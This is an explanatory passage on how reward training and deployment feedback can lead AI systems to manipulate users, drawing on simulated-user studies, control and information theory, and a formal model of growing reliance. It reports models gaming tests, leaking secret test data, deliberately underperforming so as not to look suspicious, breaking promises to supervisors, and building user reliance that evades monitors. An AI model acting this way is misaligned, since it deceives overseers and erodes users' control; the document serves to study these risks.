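It may seem surprising that a well-behaved model learned all this from thumbs-up ratings. Part of the explanation is that training makes whatever earns reward more common, even if it was rare to begin with. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, if p is the share of a model's answers that have a certain trait, one round of selection changes it by

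Δp = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for any other, w is the factor by which training multiplies each kind of answer, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose one answer in a thousand talks the user out of booking, and each round of training multiplies such answers by twice the factor for other answers. After ten rounds, they make up about half of all answers.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests the equation on small language models, using traits that do not themselves earn reward. Traits that tended to occur in better answers became more common, and those that tended to occur in worse answers became rarer, closely matching the equation's predictions. A trait that no answer showed could not spread, which limits what training by trial and error can teach. For example, a chatbot that has never questioned a user's travel plans cannot be rewarded for doing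 so. But language models produce such varied answers that they try nearly all mild forms of persuasion at some point.

### From simulated people to real ones

In the experiments with recommenders and chatbots, programs stood in for users. For a real product's training to teach it to change people, three things must be true: people are susceptible to the change, the company trains the system on results that the change improves, and the system learns through training to cause the change. The simulations assume the first two and provide good evidence for the third.

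There is some evidence that real people are susceptible. The experiments in the previous section showed that political conversations with chatbots shift people's stated views. Krueger and colleagues cite a study in which people judged a fake news story more accurate if they had seen it before. Carroll and colleagues point to work by YouTube and Meta on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, and companies have long used such methods to increase engagement. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

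Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users because repeated training on their ratings would be expensive and, in settings like drug use, unethical. They point instead to a study of paid human raters, in which training on human feedback produced models that could convince people that wrong answers were right. The study shows that models can mislead real people into giving inaccurate scores, but it doesn't show that a model learned to change its raters' wants or circumstances.

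Simulated users can also have faults that a trained system exploits, just as hide-and-seek agents exploited faulty physics to ride on boxes. Williams and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct both as the main model they trained and to simulate most of the users. A remark that talks this model out of a flight might only annoy a person. For the advice setting, they simulated users with GPT-4o-mini instead because Llama was not realistic enough.

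The result with 2% of users makes the simulations more relevant, because it no longer matters much whether the typical person behaves like a simulated user. If a few people in a hundred do, and their messages distinguish them from everyone else, a system can learn in training to identify them. The simulated users were unusually easy to tell apart because their descriptions hinted at how gullible or independent they were. Williams and colleagues got similar results without describing anyone as gullible, but real users may still give much weaker clues.

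### Feedback loops after deployment

A similar process can happen after training. A language model can read the results of its earlier actions and adjust its next one, so giving it a record of past results and an instruction to improve on them can have some of the same effects as training.

For example, a shop might have an agent write its social media posts and tell it to get as many replies as possible. Of the shop's 1,000 followers, 400 enjoy angry posts and 600 do not. A calm post gets replies from 5% of all followers, or 50 replies. An angry post gets replies from 10% of those who enjoy anger and none from the others, or 40 replies, so calm posts do better at first. But each angry post also drives away a tenth of the followers who dislike it, and the same number of people who enjoy anger take their place. After two angry posts, 514 followers enjoy anger, and the next angry post gets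 51 replies. An agent that tried a couple of angry posts would then find that they worked best and have no reason to go back to calm ones.

The model's parameters stay the same throughout, and the agent never has to plan to change its audience. Krueger and colleagues describe the same effect at a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and alienate moderates. The outlet's recommender appears to improve at its job because the readers who were hard to please have left.

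How quickly such a loop develops depends on what the agent can observe and how often it can act. An agent that never sees the number of replies cannot adjust to it. An agent that posts every hour can change its audience in an afternoon if followers react that fast, but a company that retrains its recommender once a month needs much longer.

### Reward hacking in current models

Since these simulations, reward hacking has become common in the most capable language models. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely get falsely high scores by writing programs that only work on the test cases, training on the data reserved for the final test, and playing down problems.

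More elaborate cases involve several steps. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the research group METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests, which it could use in later submissions. This combines the two kinds of reward hacking, because the model first improved its own position and then obtained a score that was a poor measure of its skill. In another case from the paper, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and handed in a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

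These tasks were technical, and the models mostly exploited files, tests and answer keys. Unlike in the booking task, people were not among the things the models could change. The cases are therefore strong evidence that training produces systems that look for ways around a task, but weak evidence that it produces systems that change their users.

Training may teach a model particular tricks, or it may teach the model to work out what will score well, which is called reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking with a few examples. In a well-known experiment, a simulated boat that was supposed to finish a race earned more points by going in circles. This was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the program had no concept of a reward to reason about. A language model that considers cheating on a test, and decides against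 it only because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

A reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents had to describe both preferences because a helpful model that learned only the grader's might assume that everyone else shared it.

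Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They then gave each version a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
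|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, though the increase was small or uncertain on some. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, they should also have responded more strongly to conflicts between, say, users and OpenAI's leadership, but those responses hardly changed. These percentages do not describe current chatbots, because o3 is now an old model and the versions tested lacked the safety training of the product people used. The results do show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking in a large commercial training run.

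Training doesn't always teach this. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The variety of the training may explain the difference. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even if it is very rare at the start, because working out what the grader rewards helps with every kind of task, while a trick helps with only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to test such explanations on real training runs, by measuring how much each of several training pressures contributes to a trait's spread.

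The answer matters for reshaping because a model that has learned only particular tricks has to come across each one during training. Williams and colleagues' chatbot discouraged bookings because doing so had earned good ratings. A reward-seeking model could work out for itself that a user with different wishes would be easier to satisfy, even if its training had never involved changing anyone's mind.

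## Does a small set of outputs mean a small effect?

Williams and colleagues' chatbot could only write text, and the fixed arm could only grab or ring a bell. Developers who restrict a system in this way usually hope to keep its effects small, but an effect can be small in two senses. A railway worker with a single lever can send a train to either of two cities a thousand kilometres apart, but not to a third. Which states a system can reach with a few outputs is therefore a separate question from how precisely it can choose among them. Control theory, the study of how to steer systems with inputs, deals with the first question, and information theory with the second.

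### Steering many variables with one input

Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, start with systems whose state x is a list of N numbers, such as temperatures or positions, that change according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here u stands for the input signals. The matrix A describes how the variables affect one another, and B describes which of them the inputs push directly. The system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. The engineer Rudolf Kalman gave a test for this in 1963. Put the columns of these matrices side by side:

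[B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B].

The system is controllable exactly when the resulting matrix has rank N, meaning that its columns point in N independent directions. B gives the directions in which the inputs push directly, AB gives the directions in which those pushes act after passing through one link, and so on. Powers of A higher than those in the matrix add no new directions.

Suppose an input drives the first of three variables, the first drives the second, and the second drives the third. A train works like this if the driver's controls change its acceleration, which changes its speed, which changes its position. With every link set to strength 1, the columns are

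B = (1, 0, 0), AB = (0, 1, 0), A²B = (0, 0, 1).

The vectors point in three independent directions, so the rank is 3 and every state is reachable. The driver can bring the train to any chosen place with any chosen speed and acceleration, although the controls act directly on only one of these quantities.

Suppose one boiler heats two identical, unconnected rooms. If each room loses heat at a rate k, then B = (1, 1) and AB = (−k, −k). Both columns lie along the same line, so the rank is 1. If the rooms start at the same temperature, they will stay that way however the boiler is run. One input can therefore control the three variables in the train but not the two in the house, because control depends on whether the variables respond to the input in different ways.

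Few agents need to be able to reach every state. The boiler cannot make one room hot and the other cold, but it can make both hot. Similarly, someone who broadcasts one message to two identical investors cannot get one to buy and the other to sell, but may be able to get both to sell. A system that fails Kalman's test may still be able to reach the one state its developers worry about.

### How many inputs does a network need?

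Kalman's test is hard to use on a large network, because the calculation is sensitive to small errors and people rarely know how strong each link is. Liu and Barabási describe an alternative that needs only a map of which links exist, because a network that is controllable for some choice of link strengths is controllable for almost all of them. In 2011, Liu, Slotine and Barabási used this to calculate the smallest number of independent signals needed to control a network. They called the nodes that receive these signals driver nodes.

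We can count driver nodes by choosing as many links as possible without letting any two start at the same node or end at the same node. A node is matched if a chosen link points to it. *Towards Optimal Robustness of Network Controllability* (2019) gives the rule that the number of driver nodes equals the number of unmatched nodes, or one if there are none. In a chain of ten nodes, all nine links can be chosen and only the first node is unmatched, so the chain needs one driver node. In a star, where a central node points to nine others, only one link can be chosen because they all start at the central node. That leaves nine unmatched nodes, so the star needs nine driver nodes. Liu and Barabási compare the star's outer nodes to subordinates who share a superior. The superior can influence all of them but can't control each one independently.

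According to *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), which summarizes the 2011 results, the number of driver nodes depends mainly on how many links each node has. Dense networks with evenly spread links need only a few. The driver nodes also tend not to be the best-connected ones. A well-connected node reaches many neighbours, but it pushes them all at once, which is little help in steering them in different directions.

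Cowan and colleagues replied that these counts leave out what the nodes do by themselves. A hot room cools, a protein breaks down and an enthusiastic customer loses interest without any signal from a neighbour. In the network, this behaviour appears as a link from a node to itself. If every node has such a link, each can be matched to itself, and a single signal can control the whole network as long as it can reach every node. In a small example from Liu and Barabási, a central node that drives two others cannot control both, but adding a link from one of the outer nodes to itself makes the whole network controllable from the centre.

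The reply depends on the nodes behaving differently from one another, since the two identical rooms also cool by themselves and one boiler still can't set them to different temperatures. But real nodes are rarely identical, so a modest change to the model can reduce the number of signals a network needs from many to one. The number of driver nodes is therefore weak evidence about how many people an agent would have to contact to influence a group.

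### Reachable but unaffordable

A state can be reachable in theory but require enormous inputs. Suppose the two rooms differ slightly, so that each hour the first keeps 50% of its temperature difference from the outdoors and the second keeps 51%, while the heating system warms or cools both by the same amount. The columns of Kalman's matrix are now (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.51), so the rank is 2 and every pair of temperatures is reachable.

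Both rooms start at the outdoor temperature, and someone wants the first to be one degree warmer after two hours and the second to be back at its starting temperature. The system would have to cool both rooms by 100 degrees and then warm them by 51. If it can change the temperature by only one degree an hour, the rooms' temperatures will never differ by more than about 0.04 degrees, however long it runs.

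Control theorists often measure this kind of effort by control energy, the sum of the squares of the inputs. Here it is 12,601, but it would be 136 if the second room kept 60% of its temperature difference instead of 51%. Distance can also increase it. In a chain where each link passes on a tenth of the signal it receives, every extra link multiplies the energy needed at the start by 100. Kalman's test gives the same answer in all these cases, so *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) recommends more quantitative measures.

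These drawbacks matter less when an agent works through intermediaries that have their own source of power. A honeyguide's call can lead to a tree being felled because the hunters supply the energy to fell it. A signal only has to be strong enough for the next person or machine to notice, and each one can pass it on at full strength.

People and machines also do not follow linear equations, though Liu and Barabási point out that a linear model can describe a nonlinear system well near a point of balance. For example, it can describe a stick balanced on a palm, where one input, the movement of the hand, controls both the stick's position and its speed, but it does not apply once the stick is lying on the floor. *Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics* (2011) uses such approximations to extend the count of driver nodes to nonlinear networks, while *Irrelevance of linear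 controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (2019) disputes that linear results carry over. The linear model also keeps A and B fixed, so it leaves out messages that change how closely people follow later ones. These results refute a general rule that few inputs can reach only few states, but they do not measure what a particular language model can do.

### Bits of optimization

A measure of precision has to compare what happens with an agent to what would happen by default. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips the box on its side and shakes it. The marble is now equally likely to be in any of the four slots along the bottom. This halves the number of possibilities twice, so it counts as 2 bits of optimization.

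More generally, let q(y) be the probability of an outcome y by default and p(y) its probability with the agent. The number of bits of optimization is

D = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y) / q(y)),

which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the marble, p is 1/4 and q is 1/16 in each of the four remaining slots, so D = log₂ 4 = 2. An agent that makes a one-in-a-thousand outcome certain applies about 10 bits.

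An agent cannot apply more bits to a distant outcome than it applies to its own outputs. To see why, let A be the agent's output and Y something that happens later. Assume that the world responds to a given output in the same way whether the agent or the default process produced it. We can then count the bits applied to the pair in two orders:

D(A, Y) = D(A) + D(Y given A)

D(A, Y) = D(Y) + D(A given Y).

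By assumption, Y depends on A in the same way in both cases, so D(Y given A) is zero. D(A given Y) cannot be negative. Therefore

D(Y) ≤ D(A).

The same argument applies to each later step, so the number of bits can only stay the same or fall as an agent's influence spreads.

With seven steps, the fixed arm could ring six times and then grab. If the default arm tosses a coin at each step to choose between ringing and grabbing, this plan is one of 128 equally likely sequences, so the fixed arm applies 7 bits to its own actions by following it. The coin-tossing arm gets the object about 17% of the time, while the plan gets it 98% of the time, which amounts to 2.4 bits. The other 4.6 bits are lost, mostly because many other sequences would also have worked.

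The answer depends on the default. If the arm never rings by default, the object never arrives without the plan, and both figures are infinite. The theorem still holds but puts no limit on the effect. It is most useful when the default is a random choice among all possible outputs. An agent that chooses one of 2ᵏ equally likely outputs can make any outcome at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it was by default.

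This limit is tight for a program that can only answer one question with yes or no, but loose for one that writes text. The yes-or-no program can at most double the probability of any outcome. Three words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 47 bits, and picking out one person from eight billion takes only about 33.

### A few lines of code

The theorem allows even a small output to have a very large effect. For example, someone could send a few lines of code, perhaps only a few hundred bits, to a server and start an AI system that goes on to change the whole world. If those lines would start the system whoever typed them, then random typing already had a tiny chance of starting it, and the sender only made that outcome certain.

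The usual reply is that the sender has not chosen a specific future. A person who drops a match in a dry forest may burn ten thousand hectares, but cannot decide which trees survive. To steer the AI system towards a particular target, the sender would need further bits to specify it.

This reply is correct, but it is less reassuring when the process follows instructions. A customer can order a piano by entering an eight-digit catalogue number, which takes about 27 bits. The customer can only get what is in the catalogue and does not choose the grain of the wood or the route of the van, but the short message can still produce a detailed and very specific result because the manufacturer has already specified most of it. An agent that can instruct capable people or programs is in a similar position.

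A limit in bits restricts how much an agent can raise the probability of a disaster, but not how severe the disaster can be. Whether to launch a missile and whether to put sugar in tea are both yes-or-no decisions. If one random output in ten would cause a disaster, an agent needs only 3.3 bits to make it certain. If only one in a trillion would, the agent needs about 40 bits, and a limit of 20 would keep the probability to no more than about one in a million. A small set of outputs therefore protects well against disasters that almost no output would cause, but poorly when the surroundings are already close to disaster.

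### What an agent gains by looking

Even this protection is weaker if the agent can see the state of what it is acting on. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and an agent can press a button that switches it from one to the other. An agent that can't see the lamp will leave it on half the time, whatever it does. An agent that can see it presses the button only when the lamp is on, and so always leaves it off. This applies 1 bit of optimization to the lamp. Yet the agent still presses the button half the time, as it would if it tossed a coin to decide, so a record of its presses alone would show 0 bits.

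The theorem seems to fail here because its assumption is false. The lamp was always on before the sighted agent pressed the button, but it may have been off on days when a coin decided. The theorem holds if we count the agent's output and observation together, since the agent has made the two match. A developer who limits only the number of outputs therefore overlooks part of what determines an agent's influence.

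Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much observation can help a controller that is trying to make a system more predictable. They measured the entropy that the controller removes, ΔH, and showed that

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C).

ΔH_blind is the most entropy any controller could remove from the system without observing it, across all starting distributions. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's choice C. By this limit, each bit of information a controller gathers about X lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

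In the lamp example, the controller reaches the limit exactly. A controller that can't see the lamp removes no entropy, because it can only leave the lamp alone or flip its switch. One that sees the lamp gathers 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, both amounts fall to 0.53 bits.

Touchette and Lloyd's proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) explains why. A controller that has looked at the system is in the same position as a blind controller facing a less uncertain system. Looking reduces the uncertainty by I(X; C) on average, and the controller can then reduce it by at most a further ΔH_blind.

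*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares ear plugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Ear plugs block sound without using any information about it. The headphones measure the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave that cancels it, so their performance is limited by how accurately they measure. We can also infer that a device is using information about its surroundings if it removes more entropy than any blind device could.

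Observation also lets small actions have larger effects. Touchette and Lloyd used a standard example of chaos, in which a number x between 0 and 1 changes at each step to r·x·(1 − x). With r at 3.7825, x jumps about unpredictably. A controller waited until x came close to about 0.736, a value at which it would stay if nothing disturbed it, and then adjusted r at each step based on the current value of x. These adjustments never had to exceed about 2%, but they held x in place until the controller was switched off, when the chaos returned. Equally small adjustments made without measuring x would only have added to the disorder.

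### What one observed bit can unlock

The limit of one bit of control per bit of information applies to the total, so a single extra bit of information can add far more than one bit of control. In a game from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a computer picks one of the 32 five-digit strings of zeros and ones at random, and a player guesses which. If the guess is right, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible, and may see some of the string's digits before guessing.

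| Digits the player sees | Entropy of the output, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

The first digit removes less than a tenth of a bit, and the last removes 2.83 bits. Touchette and Lloyd's limit still holds. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit in this game, so a player who sees all five digits can remove at most 6 bits. That player removes 5.

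*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), by dr s, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, describes a more extreme case: a lock that copies an agent's message to its target if the message begins with the right password. If the password is 0 or 1 and the rest of the message sets a million switches, an agent that has to guess the password sets the switches as it wants half the time. That gives it about half a million bits of control on average, while an agent that has seen the password gets the full million. Observing one bit therefore gains the agent about half a million bits of control, and the gain has no upper limit because the message could be longer.

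This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd. Their ΔH_blind is the best a blind controller could do from any starting distribution, including one in which the password is always 1. A blind controller could then set every switch, so their limit for the lock starts above a million bits.

The password is valuable only because someone built the lock and connected it to the switches. dr s uses a toy world, made of a string of bits and a fixed list of operations on them, to ask what else an agent would need. These operations are reversible, like the basic laws of physics, so they can move information around but never erase it.

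One requirement is knowing the rules. In a world of a million bits, it takes 20 bits to specify the position of any one of them. With one type of operation, a lock that controls a single bit takes three steps, each involving three positions, so it takes 180 bits to describe a lock that controls only one. Regular rules have shorter descriptions. With a more powerful operation, a lock on a thousand bits would take 80,000 bits to describe one bit at a time, but about 90 to describe as a single repeated instruction. A bank's payment system treats every account in the same way, which is why using it can take so little knowledge.

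A second cost is a supply of bits in a known state, which dr s calls fuel. The simple lock uses up two of them each time, although one with the more powerful operation needs none. The third cost comes from ignorance. If the agent doesn't know some of the rules, unexpected operations gradually scramble the bits it is relying on. When a fraction u of the operations in a world of N bits is unknown, the share of the agent's bits that remain intact after t operations is roughly

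e^(−ut/N).

In a world of a million bits where the agent doesn't know 10% of the operations, about 37% of the bits would be intact after ten million operations. An agent with a long plan therefore needs to know its surroundings well or make regular checks.

People have built many locks, most of them designed to give a great deal of control to whoever has the right password. An agent that can send only a short message has little influence over a company's servers, but it gains much more when it reads an administrator's password in a file, even though its set of outputs stays the same.

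### Good answers that recruit help

This leaves open whether an agent with few outputs would look for a powerful process to start. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay on the same forum, argues that such an agent might do so without wanting anything. The essay describes an imaginary language model with no goals, no memory between answers and no ability to plan for more than a few seconds. The model has learned only to give good answers.

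A user asks a model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs that code. The user reads the program and decides not to run it.

If the user ran the code, it might crash. The version in the essay misspells a variable name, so the second request would leave out the idea that the code was supposed to carry out. A working version might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders. In the worst case, some of the programs would detect that they were badly coordinated, write better versions of themselves and spread to other computers, until a large system was improving itself to get paperclips. The model at the center would be no more intelligent than before and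 would still give one short answer at a time.

According to this argument, the model can produce this result without aiming for it. Training made the model good at finding answers that work, and for many questions, one such answer is to start a process that keeps trying things. Forbidding a particular method may not help much. If the user tells the model not to call itself, it can suggest calling a different model. If the user wants only advice on running a factory, the best advice may involve a technology that is dangerous if others use it.

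The first half of the story is more convincing than the second. To write the program, the model only had to know that language models can turn simple ideas into code. Several more things have to go right before the program leads to a system that improves itself, and the essay introduces most of them with "maybe" or "perhaps". It also claims that every model will eventually cause a catastrophe through agents, which is much more than one imagined case can support.

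But the first half is enough to show why an answer's length is a poor guide to its effects. The program is only a few lines long because the computer, the language model and the online shops already exist. In the story, it has no effect because a person reads it and decides not to run it. The agents in the AI Village had their own computers, so they could have run a program like this without anyone reading it first.

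## Does a limit checked at deployment hold as people come to rely on the agent?

The user in the paperclip story read the program before running it, but a user who has already run forty useful programs from the same model may not read the next one. The model's outputs would be as restricted as they were on the first day, but they would have more effect.

### What a restriction can limit

An action restriction limits which actions, tools or outputs an agent may use. Developers can restrict the machines an agent may access, such as by running it in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. They can restrict the tools it may call, such as email or a payment system, and what it may output, perhaps to only yes or no. They can also decide who acts on the output, for example by requiring a doctor to approve each prescription. An older proposal, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom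 discussed in 2012, is an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that users of its Claude products can choose, for each action, to always allow it, require approval or block it. Someone might let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. A blocked action stays blocked until the user changes the setting, however much they come to trust the agent. An approval requirement works only while the user reads the requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated ones.

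*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes three types of environment. In a simulated environment, such as a game, an agent's effects stay within fixed boundaries, and people can often undo them. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its outputs and decide what to do. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly, and the results may be irreversible. For example, a medical AI works in a mediated environment when it suggests diagnoses for a doctor to review, and in a physical one when it gives treatment through connected devices.

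They rate what they call efficacy from 0 to 5 by combining the type of environment with how much the agent can change in it.

| How much the agent can change | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it only observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A substantial amount | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Almost everything | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend these ratings as rough guides before deployment. A developer who lets a system send only text to its users puts it in the middle column, but its row depends partly on the users. The system can change little if they question every suggestion, but almost anything they can change themselves if they follow every one. It can therefore move down the column as users come to rely on it, even if its tools and outputs stay the same.

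### A model of growing reliance

Oberman built a mathematical model of this process. In his example, a driver starts using an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the driver follows them turn by turn and could not find the way alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

The model's central quantity is the influence coefficient, ε, which is the fraction of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advisor's messages. In each round the advisor sends a message m, and the probabilities for the next state of the world are

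(1 − ε) · T₀(x) + ε · D(x, m).

Here x is the present state. T₀ gives the probabilities if the person does what they would have done anyway, and D gives them if the person does what the message directs. The messages have no effect at ε = 0, while at ε = 1 the advisor controls the person's actions as fully as if it were taking them itself.

The messages also change ε. Its value in the next round is

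ε′ = (1 − δ) · ε + η(m) · (1 − ε),

where δ is the share of reliance that fades each round and η(m) is how strongly the message builds it. The factor 1 − ε is the part of the person's behaviour that does not yet follow the advisor, so growth slows as reliance rises. If every message has an η of 0.01 and nothing fades, ε goes from 0 to 1%, then to 1.99%, and passes 50% after 69 rounds. With steady use it settles at η/(η + δ), so if 1% of the reliance also fades each round, it never gets above 50%.

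A message can build reliance without changing what the person does that day. For example, an agent might tell a driver, "Take your usual road, and ask me again tomorrow." The driver would have taken that road anyway, so a monitor that flags only messages that change behaviour would miss this one.

Oberman measures a person's power by the value they can guarantee whatever the advisor says:

W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ).

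The person chooses a policy π, the advisor chooses a policy σ for sending messages, and V is the total discounted value to the person. The formula assumes that the person chooses as well as possible, that the advisor then sends the worst possible messages, and that ε does not change.

In Oberman's simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth nothing. Alone, they would always choose the hard task. With an advisor, they can guarantee only 1 − ε per round, because a hostile advisor could direct them to the easy task whenever they follow its advice. If a kind advisor always recommends the hard task, the person gets the full value every round, but the guarantee is still 1 − ε, because they could not resist if the advice changed. Not everyone would call this a loss, but Oberman does, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that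 a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does.

### When an advisor gains by building reliance

The advisor in the model tries to collect as much of the user's approval as possible. In each round it can either give its most helpful answer or "cultivate" by sending a flattering or engaging message that builds reliance but is slightly less useful. Cultivating lowers its approval in that round by c. The advisor also gets a bonus of α · ε in every round, because Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an advisor question its answers less and rate them more highly.

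One cultivating message raises ε by η(1 − ε). If reliance doesn't fade, this adds αη(1 − ε) to the advisor's approval in every later round. With a discount rate of γ, the additions are worth

αη(1 − ε) · (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = αη(1 − ε) · γ/(1 − γ).

Cultivating pays if this is more than c. For a person who does not yet rely on the advisor at all, ε is 0, and the condition becomes

γ > c/(αη + c).

With α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An advisor that gives the future less weight than this does best by just answering. A more patient one cultivates first and stops when too little of the person's behaviour is left to bring under its influence.

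| Discount rate γ | Value of the first cultivating message, which costs 0.1 | Rounds spent cultivating | Influence coefficient afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 229 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 459 | 99% |

If ε resets to zero at the end of each session, the advisor has only that session to recover what it loses by cultivating. In a 15-round session with γ = 0.95, a cultivating message in the first round gains the advisor 0.0973 over the remaining 14 rounds, slightly less than it loses by sending the message. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.1020, which exceeds the loss. The best policy therefore cultivates in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

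This switch marks where the incentive begins, but the harm becomes serious only in longer sessions. In a 16-round session, only the first cultivating message is worth sending, so ε reaches just 1%. In a 50-round session, the best policy cultivates for 27 rounds and brings ε to 24%.

### A check, a cap and a reset

Oberman proves that a one-time check cannot guarantee any useful limit on a person's loss if it ignores the advisor's horizon. Suppose a safety team finds before release that users follow almost none of an advisor's advice, and certifies that no message can change behaviour by more than the current value of ε, the share of behaviour that follows messages. Every later message will pass this test even if ε rises, because the limit rises with it. For any limit on loss short of losing everything, some value of γ makes the advisor keep cultivating reliance until the loss is greater.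 An advisor with γ = 0.999, for example, would cause people to lose more than 95% of what they could guarantee.

A lasting cap keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. An employer could impose a 5% cap by hiding the advice from staff in 95 of every 100 cases. In the example with hard and easy tasks, this cap limits the loss to 5% of each round's value. The guarantee is weaker when one round's mistakes affect later rounds. Oberman's general bound limits the loss to the cap divided by 1 − γ, as a share of the most the person could ever lose. At γ = 0.95, a 1% cap limits the loss to 20% of that maximum, and a 5% cap guarantees nothing because the bound reaches 100%. The advisor still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap.

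A periodic reset returns ε to a starting level. If the intervals between resets are short enough, as in the 15-round sessions, the incentive to cultivate disappears. But a reset does not limit how much influence an advisor can have within a session. Someone who begins every session by following half of the advice has an ε of 50% from the first message.

It's also harder to reset a person than a program. Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but deleting a chatbot's memory doesn't change its user's habits, and ε is a property of the user's behaviour. A real reset would probably require breaks long enough for those habits to fade.

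Neither a cap nor a reset can undo a loss that the advisor has already caused. Suppose an advisor keeps telling someone to sell a house that they could never buy back. Under a 5% cap, they have a 5% chance of following the advice each round, so the chance that they have sold the house is 51% after 14 rounds and 99% after 90. Reducing ε to zero after the sale would not return the house. With resets, the advisor has to rebuild its influence each time, but every session of two or more rounds brings another chance of a sale. Both safeguards therefore work best if they are in place from the start.

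The two safeguards also don't restore lost skills. The model assumes that people remain as capable without the advisor as they were at the start, so it leaves out cases like the driver who forgets the route. Including lost skills would add a loss that neither safeguard limits.

### How far to trust the model

Oberman proved what follows from the equations but did not fit them to data. He chose 0.01 for η as an illustration. Doubling it would lower the patience threshold to 0.833, and the advisor would start to cultivate in 7-round sessions instead of 16-round ones. The 15-round figure is therefore not a recommended length for a conversation.

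The model also represents reliance as one number, although people delegate some decisions much more readily than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A language model listed the decisions and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An estimate of ε for the same people could be 30% if we count decisions about what to do, or 80% if we count decisions about how to do it.

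Someone who knows exactly what they want can safely leave more of the work to an agent, so delegating more is not always a sign of lost control either. In the same data, Claude typically took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with about 5 per instruction from a novice, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often.

People in the model either follow a message or act as if they had not read it. Real people also reason from advice. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it was poorly justified. Oberman shows that someone who can reason from messages in this way can guarantee at least as much as his formula gives, so the formula may overstate their loss. This advantage disappears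 at ε = 1, when the person follows every message whatever they infer from it.

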